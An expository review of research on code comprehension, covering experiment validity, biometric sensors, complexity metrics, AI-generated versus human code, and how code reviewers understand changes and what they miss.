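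About 54 percent of the papers studied only students, 24 percent a mixture of students and professionals, and 9 percent only professionals. The number of participants ranged from five to 277, with a median of 34.

The code was typically short and written in Java, which 45 papers used. In 38 papers, the researchers wrote at least some of the code themselves. Another 22 used open-source code, and only three used private code from industry. The median experiment had nine pieces of code. Researchers disagreed about the best length. One group used pieces of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third argued for 50 to 100. In 15 papers, researchers made participants read line by line, for instance by disguising names and removing comments. This removes the beacons that Brooks thought readers rely on, so the results may have little bearing on code with good names.

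The experiments also varied in how well they controlled for chance differences between participants. In 69 of the 94 experiments, every participant worked under all the conditions, for example reading some code with full identifier names and some with abbreviated ones. The other 25 compared separate groups, and only six balanced the groups by skill or experience. If one group happened to contain better programmers, its code would have looked easier to understand.

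None of the 95 papers examined the effects of understanding code, such as better estimates of how long a change will take. Researchers therefore know more about what affects scores on comprehension tests than about what those scores predict in a developer's work.

### How the code, the task and the participants change a result

The code in an experiment can mislead people in ways researchers did not intend. Feitelson and Avidan took six functions from real software and showed participants each one with either its original variable names or single letters in their place. For three of the functions, the original names did not make people significantly faster. Participants made mistakes only in versions with the original names. Feitelson concludes that some of the names were worse than meaningless. If another team had used the same functions to study the effect of loops, it might have blamed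 the loops for those mistakes.

A similar problem affects one of the best-known experiments in the field, in which Soloway and Ehrlich tested what happens when a variable's name does not reflect its function. They used the name `max` in code that calculated a minimum, and asked participants to fill in the missing comparison sign. The only clue to the variable's real purpose was its very large initial value. Feitelson points out that the name contradicts the code, which makes the test harder than a merely unhelpful name would. Some of the experts' difficulty with unusual code may therefore have come from being misled by the name.

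The task has to suit the feature under study. In 1983, researchers tested how indentation, the spaces that show which lines belong together, affected people's understanding of a 102-line program, and found some effect. One of their questions was whether all the variables were available throughout the program, which readers could answer by finding where each function began. A later team used single functions of 17 lines, asked participants to predict the output, and found no important effect. Feitelson suggests that the later code may have been unsuitable, because 17 lines are easy to navigate with or without indentation. Both results could hold if indentation helps people navigate code but not work out its output.

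Participants bring different knowledge to the code. An 11-line function that counts binary digits may be easy for someone who knows the operators it uses and incomprehensible to someone who doesn't. Knowing the programming language is also different from knowing the subject the software deals with. A student who writes good Python may never have managed a shop's stock. Feitelson argues that the usual contrast between students and professionals is too simple, since students close to graduation are much like new professionals, and performance tends to level off after a few years at work. Students can still be a poor choice for studying questions that depend on experience, such as how to name things so that colleagues can follow the code years later.

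The order of the tasks also affects the results. People often take longer on the first one or two because they are learning what the experiment requires. If weaker participants become discouraged and drop out, the last pieces of code will seem easier than they are. Researchers can reduce both effects by shuffling the order, but they did not do this in about a third of the experiments in which each participant worked under every condition.

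Researchers call such problems threats to validity. Internal validity means that the feature under study caused the difference in scores. External validity means that the result also holds for other people and other code. Construct validity means that the test measures understanding. The 95 papers list 376 threats, of which 39 percent concern internal validity, 41 percent external validity, and only 15 percent construct validity. The share for construct validity seems too low, given how often different measures of comprehension give conflicting results.

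### Whether artificial experiments explain the conflicting findings

Comprehension experiments often contradict one another. Chin and Holmes compare 16 studies and attribute the contradictions to small scale and a lack of authenticity. Most of the studies tested students on short, often invented pieces of code, usually in Java. Developers at work know their project, have a reason to read the code and can look at the rest of the system.

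Chin and Holmes analysed about 604,000 methods (functions) from 49 large open-source projects in five languages to show how much real code varies. Java methods of up to 15 lines averaged 235 characters, with a standard deviation of 171. The average of a random sample of 16 such methods would typically differ from the overall average by about 43 characters (171 divided by the square root of 16). Two teams that each picked 16 short methods could therefore end up with noticeably different code and might reach different conclusions about what makes code hard to read.

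They chose 16 because they believed no earlier study had shown a participant more pieces of code than that. But according to the mapping study, Buse and Weimer had every participant rate 100 pieces, and theirs is one of the 16 studies that Chin and Holmes compare. Even so, 16 pieces is more than usual, since the median experiment had only nine.

Sampling cannot explain all the conflicts. Two other teams reanalysed Buse and Weimer's code and ratings with different statistical methods and reached different conclusions about which features matter, so that disagreement must come from the analysis. Börstler and Paech found that comments made code seem more readable but did not improve comprehension, and a replication by Sampaio and colleagues found the reverse. Both teams used artificial Java code of 22 to 54 lines and tested about 105 students. More realistic code might have given a more useful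 answer, but the use of artificial code does not explain why two such similar experiments disagreed.

Chin and Holmes also acknowledge that their method cannot measure comprehension. They assume somebody understood the code because developers wrote, reviewed and kept changing it. This is plausible for a whole project over several years, but much less certain for a single method, since a reviewer can approve code without understanding it. When an agent wrote the code, there may be no human author who understood it.

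Short, controlled pieces of code are useful because they let researchers change one thing at a time. Ajami, Feitelson and a colleague wrote pieces of code that did the same job in different ways. People took slightly longer to understand loops that counted down than loops that counted up, and they made more mistakes with loops that had an unusual start or end. In code from real projects, the loops would also have differed in length, names and purpose, so the researchers couldn't have told which difference caused the effect.

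Chin and Holmes's results illustrate the problem. Methods with comments tend to be more complex than methods without them, even when the number of lines is the same. Chin and Holmes suggest that the benefit of comments and the difficulty of the code may cancel each other out. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require a controlled experiment that gives one group a method with its comments and another group the same method without them.

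Controlled experiments are better for showing that a feature of the code has an effect, while studies of real projects are better for showing whether the code in an experiment resembles what developers actually read. Combining the two is expensive. Wilson and colleagues had graduate students add functionality to programs of about 100,000 lines, and Sjøberg and colleagues recommend hiring professionals for days or months. Testing a small effect on short code before repeating the experiment with professionals on a real system would cost less than starting with the real system.

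### What sensors record

Some researchers hope to avoid the weaknesses of test tasks by measuring the body's response to code. An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks, for how long and in what order. Jbara and Feitelson used one to show that when code repeats a structure, readers give the first few instances more attention than later ones. If the recording shows that a reader never looked at a line, that is strong evidence that they did not check it, but a recording cannot show whether they understood the lines they looked at.

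Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to estimate which parts of the brain are active from changes in blood flow and oxygen use. Siegmund and colleagues found that reading code activated five regions associated with working memory, attention and language. Participants have to lie in a scanner and read short pieces of code on a special screen, and scanning costs about $500 an hour.

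Wearable sensors are cheaper and let people sit at a desk. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A wristband can record how well the skin conducts electricity. It can also measure heart rate by detecting how the volume of blood in the wrist changes with each heartbeat.

Researchers have to make two inferences to get from any of these signals to understanding. The first, that the signal reflects mental effort, has some support. Fritz and colleagues combined eye, skin and brain data to predict the difficulty of programming tasks with a precision of 84 percent. The second, that effort reveals how well someone has understood the code, is much more doubtful. A person may be working hard because they are close to the answer or because they are lost. Low effort could mean expertise or giving up. Chin and Holmes cite experiments in which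 a common measure of code complexity was related to participants' mental load but not to how well they understood the code.

*A Replication Study on Code Comprehension and Expertise using Lightweight Biometric Sensors* (Fucci, Girardi and colleagues, 2019) shows what wearable sensors can do and how far this is from measuring understanding. It repeated an fMRI study in which Floyd and colleagues scanned 29 students and trained a computer program, called a classifier, to tell from their brain activity whether they were working on code or on ordinary prose. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates for the two kinds of task, was 79 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

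In the replication, 28 computer science undergraduates wore an EEG headset and a wristband while they judged statements about nine pieces of code and 18 pieces of prose. The researchers tested each classifier on data from a student left out of its training. The best classifier using EEG reached 66 percent, and the best using skin data reached 71 percent. Heart data alone gave 87 percent, and adding the other signals did not improve it. In a second test, which held back the data of eight students at a time, heart data gave 90 percent.

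The two studies differ too much to show that a wristband is better than a brain scanner. Fucci and colleagues used different prose tasks and chose the best of eight types of classifier, while the original researchers used only one. Their classifier may also have separated code from prose partly by how long the students took. Students had up to 60 seconds for code but only 30 for prose, and the researchers analysed the signals up to the moment of each answer. One of their heart measures was a sum of pulse peaks, which grows with every beat.

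The two studies also had different results on expertise, which both measured by students' grades. In the original, the classifier was less accurate for students with higher grades (a correlation of −0.44), which suggested that code and prose look more alike in an expert's brain. The replication found no significant relationship, possibly because all its students were undergraduates from one department and differed too little in skill.

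Above all, both teams trained their classifiers to recognise what a person was reading, not whether the person understood it. If the heart result holds up outside the laboratory, a wristband could improve estimates of comprehension time by showing when a developer is reading code, but scoring comprehension would still require a test.

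## What makes code easier or harder to understand

How long it takes to understand code depends on the reader as well as the code. Xia and colleagues compared their 78 developers by experience, programming language and project phase, and found the largest differences between junior and senior developers. Experiments on the code itself have produced weaker and often contradictory results.

### The developer and the project

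Developers with less than three years of professional experience spent 66 percent of their recorded time on comprehension, compared with 56 percent for those with three to five years and 44 percent for those with more than five. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The gap between the least and most experienced groups was about four times the typical spread within a group (Cohen's d = 3.99), and researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

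The difference arose mainly in the IDE. Juniors and seniors did not differ significantly in the comprehension time they spent in web browsers or document editors. One senior developer, who had worked on more than 20 projects, could tell from a requirements document how the source code would be written, because most of the projects were similar. He or she expected to spend a lot of time understanding the code in an unfamiliar kind of project. The seniors' advantage may therefore come more from knowing a particular kind of software than from general skill in reading code.

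The study did not test understanding, so the smaller share of time seniors spent on comprehension does not show that they understood the code better. A developer may stop reading early because they recognise a familiar pattern, or because they wrongly assume the code follows one. The share also depends on what else the developer does during the recorded hours. When Xia and colleagues showed ten interviewees the results, two disagreed with this finding. One of them argued that seniors need more time for comprehension because they review code and design the architecture. In Scalabrino's experiments, described earlier, professionals were slower than students but did better.

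The comparisons by project phase and language are harder to interpret because the paper gives the same two averages for both. Developers spent 63.22 percent of their time on comprehension in maintenance projects and 53.54 percent in new development (p < 0.001, d = 1.11), and the same figures are given for Java and C#, respectively (p < 0.001, d = 0.97). The groups contained different projects, so one pair is probably a mistake. The 9.68-point gap fits the effect size for project phase, but the effect size for language implies a gap of about 8.7 points, so the error is probably in the language averages. Java developers still spent more time on comprehension than C# developers.

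Programming language and project phase also overlapped. Comprehension took 63 and 64 percent of the time in the two Java projects that were in maintenance, and between 52 and 59 percent in the other five projects. Seven projects are too few to tell whether the language, the phase or something else about those two projects made the difference. The statistical tests also treated the developers as independent, although people on the same project work with the same code, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

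One possible explanation is the number of third-party libraries each project used. The two projects with the highest comprehension time used 22 and 25, while the C# projects used between two and six. Across the seven projects, the correlation between the number of libraries and comprehension time was 0.88. Interviewees also mentioned that Java developers had a less helpful IDE. They said people often leave maintenance projects, sometimes half the team according to one interviewee, and newcomers then have to learn the code.

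### What happened in long comprehension sessions

To find out what slowed developers down, Xia and colleagues assigned one or more causes to each of the 200 long sessions they replayed.

| Cause | Sessions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Missing or insufficient comments | 92 |
| Refining web searches and browsing the results | 83 |
| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 79 |
| Meaningless names | 75 |
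| Very long classes or methods | 63 |
| Inconsistent coding style | 42 |
| Following code through related classes | 38 |
| Searching for the right document | 12 |
| Unfamiliar business logic | 0 |

In one session, a developer read a method that opened five files with readers named `br1` to `br5`, and kept going back to the definitions to check which was which. Another developer spent half an hour looking for a fault in a class of more than 2,000 lines. In 30 sessions, developers added comments after working out what the code did.

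Some of these difficulties depended on experience. Seven interviewees said code was harder to follow when it used inheritance, in which one class takes over the behaviour of another. All seven had less than five years' experience, and the experienced interviewees did not have this problem.

The table shows what was wrong with the material developers were reading, but not how much each problem slowed them down. The researchers did not examine short sessions in the same way. If about half of the short sessions also involved code with too few comments, missing comments would not explain why other sessions were long.

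### Features of the code

**Length.** Longer code is usually harder to understand, but longer functions also usually do more, so the effect of length alone is difficult to test. Chin and Holmes list Börstler and Paech's experiment among those in which greater length harmed comprehension, though its participants could partly compensate by taking more time. Ribeiro and colleagues found no effect, but their longest code sample had only 12 lines. It is also unclear whether splitting up a long function helps. Tempero and colleagues compared code divided into well-named functions with undivided code that had comments in place of the function names, and did not find that dividing it helped. This may be because the comments gave readers much the same information as the names.

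**Names.** Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional C# developers to find faults in code that used full words, abbreviations or single letters as variable names. The developers were about 19 percent faster with full words. Beniamini and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested 56 people on a ten-line C function. In such a short function, readers can keep track of what each letter stands for.

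Programmers' habits also affect which names they find easier to read. In an experiment with 135 people, Binkley and colleagues found that names written like `unitsToOrder` worked better than names written like `units_to_order`. Sharif and Maletic repeated the experiment with programmers who had mostly learned the underscore style. Accuracy did not differ between the two styles, but these programmers recognised names with underscores faster.

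**Comments.** Takang and colleagues tested 89 students on versions of a 252-line program with or without comments and with full or abbreviated names. Comments improved comprehension, but the type of name made no difference. As described earlier, Nielebock and colleagues found no effect of comments. However, they obscured the names in the commented version so that it did not contain more information than the version with good names. Their result may therefore mean that good names can convey the same information as comments, not that comments are useless.

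**Control flow.** Control flow is the order in which a program runs its steps, including its loops and conditions. Ajami and colleagues asked more than 200 professionals to work out the output of short pieces of JavaScript, and the professionals found loops harder than simple conditions. Kasto and colleagues analysed a first-year programming exam. The number of paths through the code and the depth of its nesting were associated with how well students worked out its output, but not significantly with how well they explained its purpose. Complicated control flow may therefore make code harder to trace without making its purpose harder to recognise.

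**Types.** Some languages require developers to declare what type of value each variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. In a 2014 experiment, Hanenberg and colleagues found that declared types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors, but not errors in the program's logic. An earlier experiment by Hanenberg, in which students wrote a program from scratch, had found no benefit. Declared types may help someone reading unfamiliar code more than they help its author, who already knows what each variable holds.

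**Layout.** As described earlier, experiments on indentation have reached different conclusions. The evidence on line width comes from readability ratings, not tests of understanding. Buse and Weimer found that wide lines lowered the ratings, and Dorn and colleagues found that line width was the only feature that predicted ratings in all the languages they tested.

### How complexity metrics work

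Teams cannot run an experiment on every function they write, so many use software that calculates how complex the code is. The following function lists the products a shop needs to order:

```python
def products_to_order(products):
    result = []
    for product in products:
        if product.active:
            if product.stock < product.minimum:
                result.append(product)
    return result
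```

McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. A path is independent if it includes a branch that none of the paths already counted do. Here there are four: the list is empty, a product is inactive, an active product has enough stock, or an active product has too little. Starting at one and adding one for each loop or condition gives the same answer more quickly.

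Cognitive complexity is a score meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. SonarSource, a company that makes code analysis tools, introduced it in 2017. The score starts at zero and goes up by one point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or condition. It goes up by another point for each level of nesting around a loop or condition.

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
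|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `for` | 1 | 1 |
| First `if`, inside the loop | 1 | 2 |
| Second `if`, inside the loop and the first `if` | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

A developer could replace the two conditions with a single line, `if product.active and product.stock < product.minimum:`. The cyclomatic complexity would still be four, because `and` counts as a decision. The cognitive complexity would fall from six to four, with one point for the loop, two for the condition inside it and one for `and`.

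The two metrics also differ in how they count `switch` statements, which choose between several branches according to a value. Each case adds one to cyclomatic complexity, but the whole statement adds only one to cognitive complexity, on the reasoning that a simple list of alternatives is easy to read.

Names and comments don't affect either metric. Replacing every name in `products_to_order` with a single letter would leave both scores the same but make the function's purpose much harder to work out.

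In a study of 22 open-source projects, SonarSource reported that 77 percent of development teams accepted the cognitive complexity metric, meaning that they fixed code flagged for high complexity. This shows that most teams were willing to act on the warnings, but not that the flagged code was hard to understand or that the changes made it easier.

### How well metrics predict understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics of code, documentation and developers' experience with how well people understood Java methods. None was a good measure of understanding, and repeating the study with more participants did not change the results. Only one metric was even weakly correlated with the time people took (0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1), and the strongest correlation with people's ratings was −0.13. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that combinations of metrics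 had a small but significant relationship with understanding.

Cognitive complexity did better in a later study. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner combined data from ten experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual measurements. They averaged participants' results for each piece of code and calculated how closely those averages followed the code's cognitive complexity.

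| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer over code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. But the metric was a poor predictor of whether they answered correctly, and in some experiments people did better on the more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for the difficulty by taking more time. If so, complex code might cause more mistakes when people are in a hurry, as reviewers often are, but the data cannot show this.

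The correlation of 0.54 is based on data averaged across participants. Averaging removes the differences between them, so the metric would be much worse at predicting how long a particular developer will take. Most of the code was also simple. In nine of the ten experiments, the median piece of code scored four or less, lower than `products_to_order`. The results therefore provide little evidence about the very complex functions that teams most want to find.

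Complex functions may be hard to understand partly because they are long. In the 604,000 methods Chin and Holmes studied, the number of lines had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of characters, 0.86 with the number of names and 0.71 with cyclomatic complexity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An experiment that finds complex functions hard to understand may therefore be measuring only the effect of length.

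Chin and Holmes did not include cognitive complexity, but it probably grows with length too, since loops and conditions take up lines. Researchers could separate the two by comparing functions of equal length with different amounts of nesting. A brain-scanning study by Peitek and colleagues suggests that length is not the whole explanation, because the number of lines was more weakly related to participants' concentration than other metrics were. But concentration is not the same as understanding, and the study used only 12 pieces of code.

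For now, a high score is a reasonable sign that a function will take longer to read, but a low score is weak evidence that a reviewer will understand the function correctly. Chin and Holmes propose automatic rules that would allow longer methods if they contain comments. However, a developer or coding agent could satisfy such a rule with a comment that explains nothing.

### What changes when a model writes the code

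AI-generated functions can be much shorter than human ones. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions written by people in Python, Java and C with AI versions of the same functions. For each language, three models wrote the AI versions from only the first line of the function and a short description of what it should do. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity.

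*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that average cyclomatic complexity in Java was 3.48 for human code and between 1.83 and 2.35 for the AI versions. Function names averaged 14 characters in human code and 19 in the code from two of the models.

By the usual metrics, the AI functions should be quicker to read, but they may also do less. The people who wrote the original functions knew the rest of the project and may have handled errors and special cases that the description didn't mention. A model asked for a function that "returns the number of units to order" could reasonably leave out handling for a missing stock figure. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, were also fairly old, so the gap may be a different size for current models, particularly for coding agents that can read the whole project.

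AI-generated code that developers have chosen to keep looks more like human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated code in public projects with older code from the same projects, written before the first known use of AI. The researchers identified the AI-generated code by searching for comments that credited an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". The two kinds of code differed very little in structure. The researchers suggest that developers edit AI code, or ask for new versions, until it fits the project.

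This does not contradict the finding that AI functions are shorter, because Mao and colleagues generally matched each piece of AI code with human code within 20 percent of its length, so they could not have found a large difference. Because complexity rises with length, the matching would also have removed much of any difference in complexity. Improta and colleagues found that complexity metrics were little help in identifying who had written a function once they took its size into account.

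AI and human code differed more clearly in style. Improta and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict each word or symbol in a function from the few before it. By this measure, code from different AI models was more similar to each other than to human code. A uniform style could make code easier to read, since inconsistent style was a problem in 42 of the 200 long sessions. It could also make mistakes harder to notice if faulty code looks like correct code. Neither study tested how well people understood the code, so both effects are only possibilities.

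Despite its uniform style, the AI code in the public projects contained less duplication than the human code, with about 14 percent of lines duplicated compared with 28 percent. Most of the difference came from copying between files. A reader of AI code may therefore see fewer passages they already know from elsewhere in the project, but there are also fewer copies to keep consistent when something changes.

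AI-generated files also contained more comments, though this may be partly because the researchers found the AI code by searching for comments. They counted the comments but didn't assess their usefulness. A comment that restates a line in English adds nothing for a reader who can follow the code. People can find comments helpful without understanding the code any better, so a heavily commented change could make a reviewer overconfident.

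A more basic change is that there may be no author who remembers why the code was written that way. If a colleague wrote `return 100` in the ordering function, a reviewer can ask why and learn that the supplier only sells boxes of 100. If a model wrote it, the developer who gave the instructions may know the reason, or may never have noticed the number. The model can explain the number when asked, but its explanation may not match the shop's arrangement with its supplier.

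Maintenance teams already face a similar problem when the people who wrote the code leave. AI-generated code can have this problem from the first day, unless the developer records the reasons in the code, the pull request or the instructions to the model. Neither comparison of human and AI code measured how often developers record them.

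## How reviewers come to understand a change, and what they miss

A reviewer has to understand a change that someone else designed, often in a part of the program that the author knows better. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards. Most of them took part because other developers had recommended them as great reviewers. The study therefore shows how good reviewers work, but it did not measure how many faults they missed.

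### One reviewer and one pull request

Suppose the shop's supplier starts selling only in boxes of 100. A developer changes the fourth line of `units_to_order` from `return minimum - left` to `return 100`. The pull request also updates the tests and an automatically generated list of products. Its description reads: "Supplier now ships boxes of 100, so order by the box when stock is low." The reviewer, Clara, has worked on the ordering system before.

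**Reading the description.** Clara starts with the title and description. Reviewers began by gathering context in 23 of the 25 observed reviews, and in the other two they already knew enough to skip this step. They used the title and description in 21 reviews, the team's list of bugs and planned work in 11, and earlier discussion of the pull request in 10. In a fifth of the reviews, they also had to look at other pull requests.

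Descriptions are not always reliable. In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, one developer said that a description may mention a single change when the author has made several.

**Forming an expectation.** Before she opens the code, Clara expects it to work out how many boxes will bring the stock back to its minimum. One of the observed reviewers read the title of a change that added a counter, predicted that the code would count once per request and log the result, and found that it did. Reviewers sometimes also imagined an ideal solution but didn't always insist on it. One accepted a design he did not think was better because it solved the problem and would not cause extra work later.

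**Choosing an order.** Clara's pull request is small, so she reads it from top to bottom. The observed reviewers mostly did the same for changes of up to 176 lines. With larger changes, some dealt with the easy parts first, such as generated files and renamed variables. Others started with the core of the change and followed the data from there, and others divided the change into chunks. Two sometimes liked to read the tests first because tests show what the author intended, while another preferred to read them last. Reading in chunks can make it hard to see whether the parts fit together, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading the whole change straight through.

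**Comparing the code with the expectation.** Clara now finds a fault. If a product has a minimum of 250 and 30 units are left, the shop needs three boxes, but the new code orders one. She notices this because she expected a calculation and found a fixed number. If she had expected `return 100`, she might have approved it. One observed reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". Several reviewers agreed on a solution with the author in advance, which made the review quicker. But if a reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding, the faulty code may match what the reviewer expects.

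**Tracing effects outside the changed lines.** Clara then searches for other code that uses `units_to_order`. She finds that the program also uses it to order from a second supplier, which still sells single units. The pull request doesn't mention this. One of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said that reviewing even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading "much more code than that being reviewed". In four of the 25 observed reviews, the reviewer also ran or tested the changed software.

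Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe this process using Letovsky's 1987 model, in which a complete mental model covers the program's goals, its code, and the connections between the two. Clara understood the goal and the new line of code almost immediately. She learned from her search that the line also served a second goal, which the change's author had overlooked.

**Deciding.** Clara requests changes, as reviewers did in 11 of the 25 observed reviews. Reviewers left comments without a verdict in nine and approved the change in five. Four of the five approved changes had 41 lines or fewer.

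Reviewers did not always try to understand the whole change before they decided. Some looked only at certain aspects or sections of it. In the shallowest reviews, they relied on the tests or on other people's expertise. "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI," one said, referring to the automated tests. Relying on the tests is reasonable if they cover the behaviour that matters. But whoever wrote Clara's pull request also updated the tests, and could have written one that expects an order of 100 units for every product.

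Reviewers also relied on later rounds of review to answer their remaining questions. This spreads the effort of understanding a large change over several days. It works less well when several people review the same change, because each may assume that another has studied the difficult part.

### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Both managers and programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for code review, but only 78 of the 570 comments (14 percent) were about defects. Of these, 65 were about logic, such as a wrong condition, six about high-level problems, and five about security. Suggestions for making the code cleaner or more readable were twice as common as comments about defects.

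The researchers attribute this gap to how hard it is to understand the change, which interviewees called their main challenge in review. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some interviewees complained that reviewers commented on formatting because it was easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems.

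The explanation is plausible, but the comments alone cannot confirm it. The share of comments about defects could also be low because the code's authors had already removed most defects. The sample may also have missed some comments about defects, because it included only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a wrong condition and the author fixed it without replying, the comment would not have counted. The small number of comments about design is harder to explain away, since managers expected reviewers to find design errors as well as logic errors.

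Familiarity with the code seems to make a large difference to reviews. In the survey, 91 percent of programmers said they took longer to review files they did not know, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. These are opinions, but *Modern Code Review*, the 2018 case study at Google, cites earlier research that also found that comments were more useful when reviewers knew the code.

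One of Google's first employees told researchers that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find bugs. Google also wanted more than one person to know each piece of code.

Google's reviews are small and quick. *Modern Code Review* reports that the median change was 24 lines long, fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and half of all changes went through the whole process in less than four hours. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. The researchers calculated this from activity in the review tool and other software, counting gaps of up to ten minutes as reviewing. As in the field studies of comprehension time, they could not tell whether a developer was thinking about the code during those gaps.

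The researchers also surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, and only two said that a reviewer's comments had found a bug. Each developer was answering about a single change, and most changes at Google are small. Google's developers make 20,000 changes each working day, so at that rate reviewers would find about 900 bugs a day. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but even a low rate per change can add up to many bugs.

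### Reading speed and the size of a change

Limits on the amount of code in a review go back to formal inspections, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM and described in 1976. The author and reviewers prepared separately, then met to go through the code line by line. According to Jason Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Fagan's procedure covered up to 250 lines. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule, so most organizations replaced them with reviews that each person does separately using a tool.

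Cohen founded Smart Bear Software, which sold one of these tools, Code Collaborator. His company also published a study of reviews at Cisco that recommends specific limits on size and speed. For ten months, until May 2006, 50 Cisco developers used the tool to review every change before it entered the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results of 2,500 reviews and gives this advice:

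- Review no more than 200 lines at a time if possible, and never more than 400.
- Read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article's closing summary gives the range as 300 to 500.
- Stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The tool recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects that reviewers logged. Smart Bear then compared defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, with the size of the change and the speed of the review. Defect density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines and was also low when reviewers read quickly. The article treats defect density as a measure of how effective the review was.

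Defect density is a poor measure of how much reviewers miss because it also depends on how many faults the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds four faults in a 100-line change and eight in a 400-line change. The density falls from 40 to 20 faults per 1,000 lines, but the reviewer may have missed nothing if most of the extra 300 lines only renamed variables.

The speed limit has a similar weakness. People can read simple code faster, and simple code probably has fewer faults. Investigating faults and writing them up also takes time. Fast reviews would therefore tend to have a low defect density even if reading speed had no effect on what reviewers noticed. To test the effect of speed, researchers would have to give people the same code and vary the time allowed.

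The blog mikeconley.ca quotes the study as finding that when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87 percent of cases. That figure needs to be compared with the same percentage for all the reviews, because if a few reviews found many defects and most found hardly any, most would be below average at any speed.

The article's one-hour limit adds little independent evidence, because it comes from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour. The article also says that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but it gives no data from Cisco on this.

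According to the article, the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, which would average 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few enormous changes could account for this, but the article does not give the distribution. It also leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to Cohen's book for them.

Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Cohen described the project as a study of lightweight review "using our tool". The interest matters most for the article's claim that lightweight reviews are "effective and efficient", since Smart Bear sold a tool for them. It does not obviously favour a limit of 400 lines over one of 300 or 600. The limits are doubtful mainly because of how the study measured effectiveness.

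In about 15 percent of the study's reviews, the code's author wrote notes to guide the reviewers, who found almost no defects in those changes. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the program. This shows that many reviewers were still thinking for themselves, but not that the authors had already fixed the faults.

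Later research supports keeping changes small, but the findings below don't establish a threshold at 400 lines or at 400 lines an hour. *Modern Code Review* cites studies which found that reviewers made fewer useful comments on larger changes, and Google strongly encourages its developers to make small ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that a change's size, spread and presentation affect the reviewer's workload and how well defects are detected. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) suggests that smaller changes get a faster first response, but a response's speed doesn't indicate its quality.

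The number of changed lines is also a crude measure of how much a reviewer has to understand. Replacing `minimum - left` with `100` changes one line, but Clara had to read code elsewhere in the program to see that it would produce wrong orders for a second supplier. A 500-line change that only corrects the spelling of a name could take her less time.

### What reviewers miss

Researchers can work out what share of faults reviewers catch only if they know how many faults the code contained. They rarely know this for real changes, since some faults surface years later or never. A partial solution is to look at which code later had defects. Thongtanunam (2017) found that parts of a program that later had defects tended to have received less attention from reviewers than other parts. More thorough review may have prevented defects, but reviewers may also have avoided the most complicated code,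 which was more likely to have defects anyway.

Controlled experiments can avoid this problem by using code with known faults. In one such experiment, Fregnan and colleagues showed that developers were less effective at finding defects in the files that the review tool displayed last. They also found that the number of comments fell steadily from the first file to the last.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest one reason for the decline in comments. Some of the reviewers they watched stopped when they ran out of time or energy, or when they felt that further comments would add little. If this explains the decline, reviewers could miss a fault because it is in a file near the end of the list. A team with two reviewers could reduce the risk by asking them to start at opposite ends.

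Reviewers' instructions also affect what they find. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Braz and colleagues, on finding security vulnerabilities in code review, as evidence that reviewers detect more defects when the review has a specific focus. If so, some reviewers miss faults they could recognise because they are not looking for them. In an ordinary review, they may not have been asked to think about security.

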